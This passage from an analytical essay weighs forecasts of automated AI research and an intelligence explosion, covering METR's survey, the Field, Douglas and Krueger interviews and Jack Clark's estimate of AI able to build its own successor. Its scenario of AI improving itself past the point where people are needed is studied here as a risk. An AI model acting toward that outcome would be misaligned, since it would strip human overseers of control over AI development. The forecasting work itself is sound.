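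### A threefold acceleration before 2029

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot survey of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records on other subjects. Participants estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

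Some participants also gave their answers on the assumption that AI would outperform people on month-long, open-ended research projects. The experts' median barely changed, to 20.5%, and the superforecasters' rose to 18%, so neither group thought that such AI would probably triple the pace. The experts put the probability of acceleration above 50% only on the stronger assumption that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers.

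Anthropic's doubled pace falls short of this mark but makes it look closer than the medians suggested. The pace must average three times the old one over two years, so a year at twice the old pace followed by a year at four times would be enough. The last period that counts starts at the end of 2026. The comparison is rough because METR's assessment covers one company, uses benchmark scores, and measures the change against a later period than the survey does. The survey's question also counts progress from extra chips, so a yes would not prove that AI research had started to sustain its own acceleration.

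The medians are fragile because there were only 18 participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert surveyed in November and December 2025 expected the best AI system to solve 33% of a set of 15 very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. That score is only five correct answers, but the same institute had found experts and superforecasters too cautious on three earlier benchmarks.

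Forecasting benchmark scores accurately doesn't show that someone's predictions about an intelligence explosion are reliable. When Epoch AI compared forecasts for 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. The two groups disagree mostly about what good benchmark scores imply, and one year of scores can't resolve that disagreement.

### What 25 researchers expected

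*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere, held in the same months as METR's pilot. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Yet participants expressed doubts about explosive growth in 16 of the interviews. Eleven mentioned computing power as a constraint and five mentioned data.

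Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected large obstacles. Company researchers explained the disagreement by saying they had themselves seen earlier objections fail, and sceptics replied that companies dependent on investors have reason to exaggerate. Fifteen participants distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be the harder part. Two of them thought AI would produce plenty of ideas but struggle to tell which were good, much as happened in the shadow evaluations a year later.

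The definitions limit the conclusions that can be drawn. Field and colleagues counted AI as automating research once it could "meaningfully contribute" to building frontier models. Current systems have clearly passed that bar, which is far below the workforce in Davidson and Houlden's simulation. They defined an intelligence explosion as each generation of AI building the next one faster and better, past the point where people are needed, so someone could be sure that AI will automate research in their sense and still doubt that an intelligence explosion will follow. The sample also leans towards people who care about the subject, since 157 of the 182 researchers invited did not take part, and many of those invited had published on self-improving AI.

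One participant said that a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity would show that automated research had arrived. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported gains above that mark by October 2026, when the company's progress had only about doubled in speed. The proposed sign was therefore much easier to reach than the acceleration it was meant to indicate.

### An AI that could build its successor

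In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published a forecast that is only about automation. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives a probability of 60% or more that an AI system "powerful enough that it could plausibly autonomously build its own successor" will exist by the end of 2028. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports a second figure of 30% by 2027.

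Clark relies on the combined trend across many public benchmarks, each of which has flaws. In one, a model has to speed up a program that trains a small language model. A person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. On another, which involves improving small models after pretraining, the best AI systems scored 25 to 28%, compared with 51% for human developers.

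Whether benchmark results suggest that an AI system could build its successor depends on what AI research mostly consists of. Clark argues that it is largely engineering, in which researchers scale something up, find out what breaks, fix it and scale it up again. Ideas like the transformer are rare, so a system that can't come up with them could still build the next model. Clark adds that it would improve itself more slowly than a system that also had original ideas. The forecast could therefore come true even if each new improvement took longer than the last.

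Events since May have moved in the direction Clark expected. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. They tentatively extrapolate that by mid-2028 AI will automate research projects that last months. That is still some way from building a successor without people, and observers may disagree about whether a system "could plausibly" do so even after the forecast date has passed.

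Davidson and Houlden's simulation assumes a far larger and faster workforce than Clark's event requires, so multiplying its 57% by Clark's 60% for automation is unreliable. The product is a 34% chance of automation by the end of 2028 with a threefold acceleration to follow. This is well above the 20% from METR's experts, but the acceleration could come after 2028. It could also come earlier, without full automation, as Anthropic's doubled pace suggests.
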